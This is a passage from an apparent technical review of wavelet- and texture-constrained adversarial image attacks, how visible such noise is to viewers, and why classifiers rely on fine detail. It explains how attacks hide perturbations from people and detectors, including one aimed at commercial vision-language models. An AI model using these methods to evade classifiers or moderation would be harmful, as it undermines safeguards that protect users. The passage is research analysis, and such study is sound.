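SSAH (semantic similarity attack on high-frequency components), from the 2022 paper by Luo and colleagues, allows changes to every subband but penalizes changes to LL. The attack has two parts.

The first part replaces the usual loss. Instead of the classifier's scores, it uses the features that the network computes just before them, which are a long list of numbers describing the picture. The attack processes a batch of pictures together. For each one, it lowers the cosine similarity s between the features of the altered picture and those of the original, and raises the similarity t to the least similar picture in the batch. The loss is

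max( 0, α · s − β · t ), with α = max( 0, s − m ) and β = max( 0, 1 + m − t )

The weights α and β make the attack push hardest on whichever similarity is furthest from its goal. A larger margin m makes the attack gentler by letting it stop sooner. If t stays at 0.1, the loss reaches zero when s has fallen from 1 to 0.30 with m = 0, to 0.45 with the default m = 0.2, and to 0.61 with m = 0.4.

The second part is the wavelet penalty. The attack splits the picture with the Haar transform, throws away LH, HL and HH, and converts LL back into a picture of the original size, written φ(x). It does the same with the altered picture x′ and adds up the differences:

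D(x, x′) = Σ | φ(x) − φ(x′) |

With the Haar transform, φ replaces every pixel by the average of its 2-by-2 block, so the penalty depends only on changes in those averages. Adding 4 to HH in the flat block of 100s leaves the average unchanged, and the penalty is 0. Adding 4 to LL raises the average by 2, and summing this change over the four pixels gives a penalty of 8.

The attack minimises the feature loss plus λ times this penalty, with λ normally at 0.1. It also avoids clipping. Each pixel is a function of a hidden variable r,

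x′ = ( tanh(r) + 1 ) / 2

which lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of r. Noise can't leak between subbands through clipping, as it does in WaveTransform, but nothing forbids a change to LL if it helps enough with the feature loss.

On undefended networks, the penalty lowers the attack's success rate only slightly. SSAH changed the label of 99.94% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 98.01% of ImageNet photographs with the penalty, compared with 99.96% and 98.56% without it. On ImageNet, the penalty cut the average change in the coarse version from 1.05 to 0.06, by Luo and colleagues' measure.

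The constraint lowers the success rate more when the attack pushes the features less far. With the margin at 0.4 on CIFAR-10, SSAH succeeded 82.02% of the time with no penalty and 60.98% of the time with λ at 1. With margins between 0 and 0.2, the success rate was fairly stable for any λ from 0.1 to 1. The near-perfect rates therefore depend on pushing the features much further than a margin of 0.4 requires. The constraint weakens the attack in every case, but an ordinary network is so easy to fool that the weakened attack usually still changes the label.

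### Sky and grass

Luo and colleagues justify the penalty with their example of dense bubbles beside a plain area, but the penalty doesn't measure texture. Because φ only takes averages, φ(x) − φ(x′) depends only on the perturbation, so a given perturbation receives the same penalty on the bubbles as on the plain area.

Suppose a photograph shows a lawn under a plain sky, and the standard deviation in a 3-by-3 square is 1 grey level in the sky and 20 in the grass. The attacker can either add a one-pixel checkerboard of ±4 levels or brighten every pixel by 4 levels. The table compares SSAH's penalty with the 2018 formula, which divides each change by the local standard deviation. Both figures are totals for a 2-by-2 block.

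| Change | SSAH's penalty | 2018 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard on the sky | 0 | 16 |
| Checkerboard on the grass | 0 | 0.8 |
| Tint over the sky | 16 | 16 |
| Tint over the grass | 16 | 0.8 |

SSAH gives the checkerboard on the sky no penalty, while the 2018 formula gives it a penalty as high as any in the table. The reverse is true for the tint over the grass.

Which penalty better matches what people see depends on how they view the image. A ±4 checkerboard on the sky is invisible at normal viewing distance, so SSAH is right to treat it as harmless there, but it is visible at 400% zoom. SSAH's penalty relies on people seeing fine detail poorly, while the 2018 formula relies on masking, which still partly works when someone enlarges the picture. SSAH is too strict about the tint, because a viewer without the original would probably not notice that a lawn is slightly brighter all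 over.

The penalty also depends on how a pattern lines up with the Haar blocks. Consider vertical stripes two pixels wide, alternately 4 levels lighter and darker than the sky. If each stripe lines up with a column of blocks, every block's average changes by 4 and the penalty is 16 per block, as high as for the tint. If the stripes shift sideways by one pixel, each block contains one light column and one dark column, so the averages don't change and the penalty is zero. The stripes look the same in both positions. At 32 pixels per degree they have a frequency of 8 cycles per degree, and noise at that frequency and orientation becomes visible on plain grey at about 3 levels. SSAH can therefore add a pattern that people may well see without incurring any penalty.

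In the example that Luo and colleagues show, the noise gathers in edges and complex textures as the attack proceeds, while the version without the penalty also adds noise to some of the smooth background. The penalty can't draw noise towards texture directly, but it may do so indirectly if the network responds mostly to average brightness in smooth areas and more to fine detail in textured ones. The hidden variable r could also contribute. The same step in r changes a pixel at 95% of full brightness only about a fifth as much as a mid-grey one, so a very bright sky changes slowly.

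An attack could combine the two penalties by applying Watson's masking rule to each wavelet coefficient. A checkerboard on the sky would then receive a smaller penalty than coarse noise there, but a larger one than a checkerboard on the grass.

### Hidden pictures and trained generators

Some earlier attacks used wavelets for steganography, hiding one picture inside another. The attacker adds a faint version of the hidden picture's wavelet coefficients to those of the visible one, so that the classifier responds to something people don't see. Anshumaan et al. discuss two such attacks, one by Yahya and colleagues and one by Ud Din and colleagues, and report a fooling rate of 84.77% for the latter, against 99.95% for WaveTransform. A lower rate would be expected, because the hidden picture already exists, while WaveTransform's noise is computed to fool the particular network.

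More recent work trains a neural network to produce the noise. Bi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Example Generation Method Based on Wavelet Transform*, present one called Wavelet-AdvGAN. After training, its generator takes a picture and outputs a perturbation in under a hundredth of a second, where the Carlini-Wagner attack needs more than a second. During training, the generator has to fool the target classifier and also a second network that tries to tell altered pictures from originals. A third term in its loss compares the subbands of the two pictures:

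0.4 · D_LL + 0.2 · D_LH + 0.2 · D_HL + 0.2 · D_HH

The weights only mildly favour preserving LL, since the three detail subbands have a combined weight of 0.6. SSAH, by contrast, gives the detail subbands no weight.

Each D approximates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much a set of values must change to become another set. The method compares the coefficients' values but ignores their positions. If the detail coefficients are 0 in a patch of sky and 5 in a patch of grass, and the attack swaps them, the distance is essentially zero because the set of values is the same. The term therefore discards the location information that distinguishes wavelets from a spectrum. In practice, the second network probably discourages such large rearrangements.

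On CIFAR-10, Wavelet-AdvGAN fooled five networks trained on augmented images, but not adversarial ones, 95.5% to 96.7% of the time. Removing the subband term lowered the success rate by an average of only 0.74 percentage points, while removing a separate module that uses wavelets to pick out important local features lowered it by 3.68.

Bi and colleagues also claim that their noise is sparser than that of two similar generators, meaning it changes fewer values. It changes 3,061 of the 3,072 values in an image, compared with 3,062 and 3,063 for the other two, so all three attacks change nearly every value. The published norms also conflict. The largest change to any value is 0.0079, which would limit the L_2 norm to about 0.44, but the paper reports 1.9975. At least one of these figures must be wrong or on a different scale.

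### Noise that depends on the coefficient

*T-MLA* instead attacks neural image codecs, which are networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it. The attacker wants a picture that looks normal before compression and bad afterwards. The attacker also tries to keep the wavelet coefficients looking normal, because ordinary PGD noise shows up clearly in the detail subbands of flat areas, where a detector could find it.

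The attack uses a three-level Haar transform, which gives nine detail subbands and one coarse version, and it alters all ten. Each coefficient w has its own noise value n, and the new coefficient is

w′ = sign(w) · log( e^|w| + n )

For small n, this changes the coefficient's size by about n · e^(−|w|), so weak coefficients change more than strong ones. Kalmykov and colleagues reason that strong coefficients belong to edges and contours, where changes are easy to see, while weak ones belong to faint texture and grain. This reasoning agrees with the research on edges but conflicts with contrast masking.

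At the finest level, the formula gives gravel and an almost flat sky nearly the same amount of noise. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a coefficient of 20 grey levels in gravel is about 0.08, and e^(−0.08) is 0.92. Noise on the gravel is therefore 92% as strong as on the sky. Even the sharpest possible edge, from black to white within a block, only reduces the noise to 37%.

The effect is much greater in the coarse version. After three levels, each of its coefficients is eight times the local average brightness. For mid-grey, the coefficient is 4 and e^(−4) is 0.018, so the formula suppresses almost all of the noise. In a nearly black area it suppresses very little. The attack also caps n at smaller values at coarser levels, from about 0.097 for the finest detail down to about 0.017 for the coarse version. Together, the formula and the caps keep most of the noise out of the coarse brightness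 except in dark areas, much as SSAH's penalty does.

Kalmykov and colleagues tested the attack on three codecs and averaged the results over pictures from three collections. PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means the picture is closer to the original.

| Codec | Attack | PSNR before compression | PSNR after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020-Anchor | PGD | 40.15 | 8.89 |
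| Cheng2020-Anchor | T-MLA | 55.82 | 25.03 |
| Cheng2020-Attention | PGD | 30.67 | 6.39 |
| Cheng2020-Attention | T-MLA | 49.14 | 25.20 |
| LIC-TCM | PGD | 34.37 | 11.00 |
| LIC-TCM | T-MLA | 54.31 | 25.71 |

T-MLA's perturbations were much smaller than PGD's, but they also did much less damage. T-MLA is designed to produce a PSNR of about 25 after reconstruction, while PGD nearly destroyed the pictures. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, is a fairer comparison. On the first codec, APGD did about as much damage as T-MLA, with a PSNR of 25.18 after reconstruction, but its altered pictures had a PSNR of only 42.10. APGD typically changed a pixel by about 2 grey levels, and T-MLA by about 0.4.

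The researchers also applied the same logarithmic formula directly to pixels, without wavelets. On the first codec, this gave a PSNR of 43.42 before compression and 21.32 after. The damage was somewhat greater than T-MLA's, but the perturbation was about four times as large. The wavelets therefore seem to account for much of the improvement, at least on that codec. It is unclear whether they would help as much against a classifier, because a codec reproduces every part of a picture, while a classifier only has to produce a label.

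A further experiment varied the number of levels. With one level, T-MLA's noise collected on a flat wall in the example photograph. With two or three, it moved to more textured areas, such as the lettering on a cap, although the PSNR before compression stayed between 54.3 and 55.1. The formula doesn't explain this shift, since it favours weak coefficients at every level, and one photograph can't establish a general rule. But the example shows that two attacks with the same wavelet, the same formula and nearly the same amount of noise can put that noise in very different places.

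## Whether viewers notice the constrained noise

Papers that confine noise to texture or fine detail usually offer computed scores and a few example pictures as evidence that the noise is invisible. Neither the SSAH paper nor the WaveTransform paper reports a test with viewers. The scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but each relies on assumptions about what people see, and some measure almost the same thing that the attack minimises. Other researchers have tested how well people notice adversarial images, and several checked the scores against viewers' answers.

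### What the scores measure

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images one small window at a time and averages the results. The score for a window is the product of three terms:

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)/(μ² + μ′² + C₁) × (2σσ′ + C₂)/(σ² + σ′² + C₂) × (c + C₃)/(σσ′ + C₃)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the original window, and μ′ and σ′ are those of the altered one. The covariance c is high when both windows are light and dark in the same places. The terms compare brightness, contrast and pattern, and identical windows score 1. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ keep the score stable in dark or flat areas.

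UIQI, the universal image quality index, is an older version of the SSIM formula without the constants. Some papers multiply it by 100. The table gives both scores for random noise with a standard deviation of 4 grey levels, using the usual SSIM constants.

| Window | SD of the original | SSIM | UIQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted wall | 1 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Gravel | 20 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sky beside a roof edge | 72 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

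Both scores are lower for noise on the wall than on the gravel, which is in line with contrast masking. But both are highest beside the roof edge, where people see noise easily, so they are wrong at edges in the same way as the 2018 attack formula. An attack that favours pixels with a high local standard deviation will therefore score well on SSIM even where masking doesn't hide the noise.

Anshumaan et al. report average UIQI scores above 99 out of 100 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both for WaveTransform and for the ordinary pixel attacks FGSM and PGD. The scores therefore don't show that using wavelets made the noise harder to see.

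The UIQI scores also look too high for FGSM, which changed every value by 0.03, or about 7.7 grey levels. In a window of gravel with an SD of 20, noise that strong would lower UIQI to about 93. A score of 99 needs an SD of about 54, which is closer to the variation across a whole photograph than within a small window. The scores may come from treating each picture as one large window. If so, noise in the sky would barely affect the score, because the contrast between sky and ground would be much larger.

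LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses a simple version. At each position in several layers, it scales the vector of channel responses to length 1, then divides it by the square root of the number of positions in that layer. It joins the results into one long vector per image and takes the Euclidean distance between the two vectors.

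For example, suppose two channels respond to one spot with strengths of 3 and 4 in the original and 4 and 3 in the altered copy. Scaled to unit length, the responses become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. If the altered copy's responses were 6 and 8, double the original's, the distance would be zero, because only the ratio between channels counts. AlexNet tends to give distances about twice as large as ResNet-50 does, so LPIPS figures from papers that use different networks may not be comparable.

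FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of images. It runs both sets through Inception v3 and compares the averages of the resulting features and the way the features vary. For a single feature with averages m and m′ and standard deviations s and s′, the distance would be

(m − m′)² + (s − s′)²

If a feature has the values 2, 4 and 6 in three originals and 6, 2 and 4 in their altered copies, FID is zero even though every picture has changed. FID can also overstate the visible change. It uses features from Inception v3, which is a classifier, so noise that disturbs classifiers can raise FID even if no one can see it.

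### Scores that an attack already minimises

On ImageNet, SSAH has a much better FID than the Carlini-Wagner attack, 3.90 against 12.14, although its average L_2 norm is larger. Luo and colleagues also report LF, a measure of low-frequency distortion, and an estimate of perceived colour difference. Lower is better on all four measures. PerC-AL, another attack in their comparison, minimises colour difference. All four attacks they compared changed the label at least 98% of the time.

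| Attack | L_2 | Colour difference | LF | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.51 | 152.51 | 0.67 | 12.14 |
| PerC-AL | 4.35 | 90.62 | 1.59 | 11.56 |
| SSAH without the wavelet penalty | 2.34 | Not given | 1.05 | 4.63 |
| SSAH | 1.81 | 124.32 | 0.06 | 3.90 |

Carlini-Wagner, which minimises L_2, has the lowest L_2 distortion. PerC-AL has the lowest colour difference, and SSAH has the lowest low-frequency distortion (LF). Each attack does best on the measure closest to its own objective, so which attack ranks as least visible largely depends on the measure used.

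SSAH is evaluated on nearly the same quantity it minimizes. Its penalty is the sum of the absolute changes to the picture's coarse version, and LF is the Euclidean length of those changes, averaged over the test images. The fall in LF from 1.05 to 0.06 shows that the penalty works as intended, but it is weak evidence about what viewers notice. A fine checkerboard across the sky would leave both the penalty and LF at zero, even if it were strong enough to see easily. IFAP's frequency similarity score is circular in the same way.

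FID is more independent of the penalty, and it improved much less. It was already 4.63 without the penalty, so the rest of SSAH's design accounts for about nine tenths of the advantage over Carlini-Wagner. Adding the penalty lowered FID by 16% and the L_2 norm by 23%, so weaker noise might explain the whole improvement. Removing the adaptive weights α and β raised FID from 4.63 to 5.83, a larger change than the penalty made. The penalty lowered FID more when the attack aimed for a particular wrong label, by 26% (from 8.64 to 6.42), while the L_2 norm fell by 22%.

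The comparison with Carlini-Wagner may also be unfair. Luo and colleagues set its κ to 40, so the attack kept widening the wrong label's lead long after the label had changed. That probably disturbed the features of other classifiers, including the one that FID uses, more than a lower κ would have.

The L_2 figures also warrant caution. The same comparison reports L_2 norms between 27 and 92 for four attacks with an L_infinity budget of 8/255, but that budget allows an L_2 norm of at most about 12.2 for 224 by 224 images, the usual size for ResNet-50.

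Luo and colleagues state that FID generally agrees with human judgement, but the viewer studies described below did not test this claim. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) avoids circularity more directly by using human judgement instead of the L_1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) to guide the attack's evolutionary search. This is too slow for most purposes because someone has to look at every round of candidates.

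### Turning up the noise until someone notices

By the late 2010s, several groups had begun to test whether pixel norms match what people see. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had.

An earlier study by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) used tiny pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. According to Sen and colleagues, people sometimes put two altered copies into different categories even though both were the same distance from the original by the L_0 (number of changed values), L_2 or L_infinity norm. The result is evidence against those norms as measures of similarity, but it is not much evidence about whether changes are invisible, because people usually notice a change long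 before it makes them miscategorize the picture.

Sen and colleagues looked for the point at which viewers first notice a change. They used three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square. Online workers started from the original and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step. They could also weaken it, and they submitted the picture when it looked just noticeably different. The study used ten types of perturbation, eight made by hand from dots and boxes and two computed with FGSM and PGD. Four extra trials, in which a picture suddenly became very noisy, were attention checks. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all four.

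Participants noticed some perturbations more easily than others with the same L_p norm, which measures the size of the changes but not their location. In the cat photograph, the researchers changed 288 red values, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes when each value was altered by 62 grey levels, and those around the eyes at 37. An attack that hides noise in the busy detail of an eye might be expected to fail in this way, although the changes there were also packed more closely together.

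In the panda photograph, participants noticed a brightness change in a central square of 101 by 101 pixels at a median of 6 levels, but needed 9.5 levels when the change covered the whole picture. The larger perturbation was harder to see, which is inconsistent with measuring visibility by any L_p norm. Sen and colleagues suggest that the panda's black and white fur made the edge of the square stand out.

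These results show that no L_p norm exactly predicts what people notice. SSIM and the distance between the features in Inception v3's last hidden layer also failed. In the macaw photograph, people noticed scattered red dots at a median feature distance of 1.8, but PGD noise only at 13.6. The L_3 norm, which gives large changes more weight than L_2 does, came closest to matching people's answers, but it still varied a lot between perturbations.

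The study also gives a rough threshold for ordinary adversarial noise. The median participant noticed FGSM noise on the panda when each value had changed by about 4 grey levels, half the usual budget of 8. PGD noise on the macaw was noticeable at a root-mean-square change of about 2 levels. But many participants never noticed a change to a single pixel's red value, even at 128 levels. A lone altered pixel may therefore be harder to find in a photograph than the earlier example of a dot on gravel suggests, at least if only one colour channel changes.

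### Rating the damage side by side

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) tested more scores under better-controlled conditions. Eighteen people sat in a laboratory with calibrated lighting, about seven picture heights from the screen. At that distance, a 299-pixel picture has roughly 37 pixels per degree of visual angle, close to normal desktop viewing. Participants saw each original on the left and its altered copy on the right, and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

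The 360 altered pictures came from 12 photographs, with six attacks applied to each at five strengths. The researchers compared the average ratings with 15 image scores and three norms. Their measures included the ordinary correlation after fitting a curve and how closely each score's ordering of the pictures matched that of the ratings.

| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
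| MAD, the best score tested | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L_2 norm | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| UIQI | 0.901 | 0.907 |
| L_infinity norm | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that L_p norms are unsuitable for measuring visible damage. Their data support this for L_infinity but not for L_2, which ranked the images more accurately than SSIM or UIQI. PSNR has the same rank correlation as L_2 because it uses the same squared differences.

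The high correlations partly reflect the wide range of strengths. The FGSM budgets ran from 0.002 to 0.4, or from half a grey level to 102 grey levels. Over such a range, almost any measure that rises with the strength of the noise will correlate with viewers' judgements. Such a measure may still fail to predict which of two faint perturbations people will notice, which is the comparison that matters for a texture constraint. None of the six attacks placed its noise according to texture, so the study also did not test whether SSIM correctly accounts for masking.

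### Same or different

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how often people notice a perturbation of fixed strength. Online workers saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. When the two images were identical, people called them different 4.1% of the time.

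This study provides the strongest support for LPIPS. For each attack and strength, it compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of people who noticed a difference. With AlexNet as the network, the correlation was 0.94. Even a network with random weights did better than the L_2 norm. These results lend some support to comparisons that rely on LPIPS, such as those for *IAP*'s patches. But a correlation between group averages does not show that LPIPS can be used to determine which of two similar pictures has the more visible noise.

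The result appears to conflict with that of Sen and colleagues, who rejected a distance based on a neural network, but the two distances are quite different. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of Inception v3, whose features are close to the final label. They also computed the FGSM and PGD noise on the same network, so the attacks were likely to produce large distances there before anyone could see the change. LPIPS combines several layers, including early ones that respond to edges and simple patterns, and Laidlaw and colleagues calculated it on AlexNet while attacking a different network.

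The studies also set different standards. Sen and colleagues tested whether people began to notice every kind of perturbation at the same distance. Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether more people generally noticed perturbations at larger distances. A measure can easily fail the first test, which is stricter, and pass the second. The perturbations differed too. Most in the earlier study were hand-made dots and boxes, while the later study used only computed attacks.

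LPIPS becomes less reliable when an attack is optimised directly against it. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that maximise the classifier's error within an LPIPS limit. With the limit at 1, people noticed a difference 25% of the time for one attack and 45% for the other. The first may have stayed further below the limit, but an attacker who reports only the limit would give the same number for both.

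### With and without the original

All three experiments let viewers compare the altered picture with the original, but in many real situations they can't. Someone checking uploads to a website sees only the uploaded file, but a photographer who adds protective noise to a portrait can compare it with the original.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents M-Attack-V2, which targets commercial models that take both images and text, such as GPT-6 Astra. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 untouched pictures in random order, without the originals for comparison, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". At a budget of 16/255, they flagged 42% of the altered pictures and 2% of the untouched ones. At 8/255, they flagged 27.4% and 6.9%. If participants flagged some pictures by guessing, and guessed equally often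 on both kinds, they detected the noise in about 41% of altered pictures at the higher budget and 22% at the lower one.

These figures can be set beside the earlier ones, although the attacks, photographs and screens all differed.

| How viewers saw the altered picture | Change per value, in grey levels | Share noticing | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping up from the original in place | About 4 (FGSM, panda) | 50% | Not measured |
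| Before or after the original, with a blank between | Up to 4 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Before or after the original, with a blank between | Up to 8 | 39% | 4.1% |
| On its own | Up to 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| On its own | Up to 16 | 42% | 2.0% |

Viewers seem most likely to notice the noise when one picture replaces another in the same spot, because the changed pixels flicker and the eye is good at detecting flicker. The blank screen in Laidlaw and colleagues' test removes that cue, so viewers have to rely on memory. A side-by-side comparison also has no flicker, but viewers can look back and forth for as long as the pictures stay up.

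A viewer without the original has to judge whether the picture looks natural. Speckle in a clear sky looks wrong, while extra roughness in gravel could easily belong to the scene, so moving noise from sky to gravel should help most when the original is missing. SSAH discourages uniform tints, which show up mainly in a comparison, and permits fine speckle in the sky. It may therefore be better suited to cases where viewers have the original than to cases where they don't.

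Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. They showed each of ten participants 40 pictures, ten from each attack, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. The participants thought half the pictures were untouched, but all 40 contained noise, so the results rank the attacks and do not give detection rates.

| Attack | Average L_2, as published | Share picked as altered |
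|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.057 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.060 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.044 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 0.036 | 30% |

AnyAttack and SSA-CWA have nearly the same norms, but people picked AnyAttack's pictures far more often. The arrangement of the noise must then strongly affect how visible it is, which is encouraging for the idea behind texture constraints. But there were only ten participants, and the attacks differ in too many ways to show which arrangement is best.

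### Testing the constraint itself

To show that a texture or wavelet constraint hides noise, a study would need to test viewers on images from the same attack with and without the constraint, at equal success rates. None of the studies described here does this.

The nearest comparison in Laidlaw and colleagues' data is an attack that alters the frequency coefficients used in JPEG compression. At its highest strength, it succeeded 44.0% of the time, and people noticed the changes in 51% of the images. An ordinary L_infinity attack with a budget of 4/255 had almost the same success rate, 44.3%, but people noticed only 11%. This is a poor result for working with frequencies, but it doesn't fairly test the argument for texture, because the JPEG attack doesn't confine its noise to fine detail. The researchers also ran each attack against a classifier trained to resist that particular attack, so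 the two success rates come from different classifiers.

Among the work on texture, the study of tAdv by Bhattad and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a picture's own texture can hide noise, but it did not test this because tAdv brings in texture from another image.

Luo and colleagues could run a better test with the images they already have. SSAH succeeds almost equally often on ImageNet with and without the wavelet penalty, so showing viewers both sets of images would measure the penalty's benefit directly. To distinguish a detection rate of 20% from one of 15% by the usual statistical standards, the study would need about 900 independent judgements of each version, about as many as Laidlaw and colleagues collected for each attack and strength.

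The test might still find no difference, because both versions may already be invisible. The largest change to any value averaged about 0.01 with or without the penalty, or between 1 and 4 grey levels allowing for rounding. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, people noticed only 7% of L_infinity perturbations limited to 2 levels, against a false-alarm rate of 4.1%, so a constraint can't make perturbations that small much harder to notice.

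The comparison would be more informative with noise that people often notice when it is unconstrained. M-Attack-V2 at 16/255 is one candidate, since viewers flagged 42% of its pictures even without seeing the originals. An attack on an adversarially trained classifier is another, because it needs stronger noise. In either case, the researchers would have to adjust the constrained version, probably by strengthening its noise, until it succeeded as often as the unconstrained one.

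## Why classifiers respond to fine detail and texture

The argument for texture also assumes that classifiers respond to changes that people overlook. Classifiers might use fine detail that people can barely see, or textures that people see easily but seldom need to recognize an object. Researchers have found some evidence for both, but the two have different implications for an attacker because only the fine detail is hard to see.

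### Elephant skin on a cat

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify images by texture or by shape. CNNs are classifiers that apply small filters across the whole image. The researchers used style transfer, which gives one image the texture of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose one of 16 categories. Four networks classified the same images.

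| Viewer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out the many answers that matched neither cue.

The training images seem to explain much of the difference. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, it classified by shape over texture 81% of the time. They also tested a network limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10.0% of the repainted ones. A network can therefore do fairly well on ordinary photographs without using overall shape.

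Later work disputes the label "texture bias". Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the transferred textures included colours and pieces of outline, and also filled the background. People answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have nudged them towards choosing by shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that people often disagree about which category the textures represent. Their agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

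Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time instead. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and disrupted local shape by cutting each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffling the pieces. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Viewer | Texture reduced | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|
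| People | 97.9% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2, a newer CNN | 92.5% | 64.7% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 94.9% | 75.8% |

They conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape. However, the two treatments were not equally severe, because the filter left about half of the fine detail, while shuffling also added artificial borders. For an attacker, the first column matters more than what the bias is called. When surfaces are smoothed, people lose almost no accuracy but an older network loses a fifth of its accuracy, so the network uses detail that people can do without. For CLIP, the difference from people is only three points.

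Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for texture bias in real photographs. They recorded which objects a network predicted for 362,880 pictures of pure texture, sorted into 56 types such as "grid" and "fluffy". They then assigned each photograph the texture type whose typical network output was closest to the output for that photograph. Networks were up to 67 percentage points more accurate on photographs with the most common texture for their class. Over 90% of the photographs in ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks confidently mislabel, had a texture other than the usual one for their true class.

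This method is partly circular. If a network labels a photograph of an insect "honeycomb", its output will resemble its output for honeycomb-like textures, even if the photograph contains no such texture. Mislabelled pictures will therefore tend to receive mismatched textures. Ten graduate students chose the same texture as the method 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The assignments therefore have some basis in the pictures, but they are too unreliable to support the exact figures.

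### Labels from nearly blank pictures

*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) used a Fourier transform to split each CIFAR-10 picture into a coarse copy, containing the waves that repeat up to 12 times across the picture, and a fine copy, containing the finer waves. To a person, the coarse copy looks much like the original and the fine copy looks almost blank. For eight pictures, a ResNet-18 network labelled the original and the fine copy correctly but mislabelled the coarse copy.

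The researchers chose those eight pictures as illustrations, so the pictures don't show how often this happens. In another of their experiments, a network trained only on coarse copies classified 75.2% of ordinary test pictures correctly, while one trained only on fine copies scored 10.0%, the same as guessing. This seems to be evidence against the importance of fine detail, but the test pictures also contained strong coarse waves, which were absent from the second network's training pictures.

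In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered the training and test photographs in the same way, leaving only fine detail that was nearly invisible until they amplified it. A network trained on these photographs still classified about 50% of the filtered ImageNet test photographs correctly, out of 1,000 possible classes. Fine detail therefore contains enough information to identify many objects. However, this network had nothing else to learn from, and an ordinary network may use fine detail much less.

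### How training changes sensitivity

Yin and colleagues also measured which waves disturb a trained network. They added waves of equal L_2 norm to test images, one at a time, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the coarsest waves. Adversarial training made it much less sensitive to fine waves but slightly more sensitive to the coarsest ones.

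Other kinds of damage showed the same trade-off. Adversarial training raised accuracy on pictures with speckle noise from 70.4% to 81.8%, but lowered it on pictures with artificial fog, a coarse disturbance, from 90.0% to 72.6%. The waves in the sensitivity test were strong, with a root-mean-square change of at least 18 grey levels, so the test gives little evidence about faint noise.

People recognize objects using a narrower range of detail than neural networks do. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) measured how much noise at each spatial frequency interferes with recognizing objects. People relied on a band one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The networks' band was two to four times as wide, and adversarial training increased the mismatch. Noise outside the human band can therefore disrupt a network without making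 the object harder for a person to recognize, though the person may still see the noise.

The effect of fine detail also depends on the type of network. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared CNNs with vision transformers (ViTs), which divide a picture into patches and combine information from all of them. They removed the fine waves from adversarial images and restored them step by step. With only the coarsest waves, CNNs did about equally well on altered and untouched CIFAR-10 pictures. As finer waves returned, accuracy on the altered pictures rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, so the damaging noise was in the medium and fine waves. Transformers were 10 to 20 points less accurate on altered pictures than on untouched ones even with only coarse waves. An attack confined to fine detail may therefore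 lose more of its strength against a transformer than against a CNN.

### Where the noise lies

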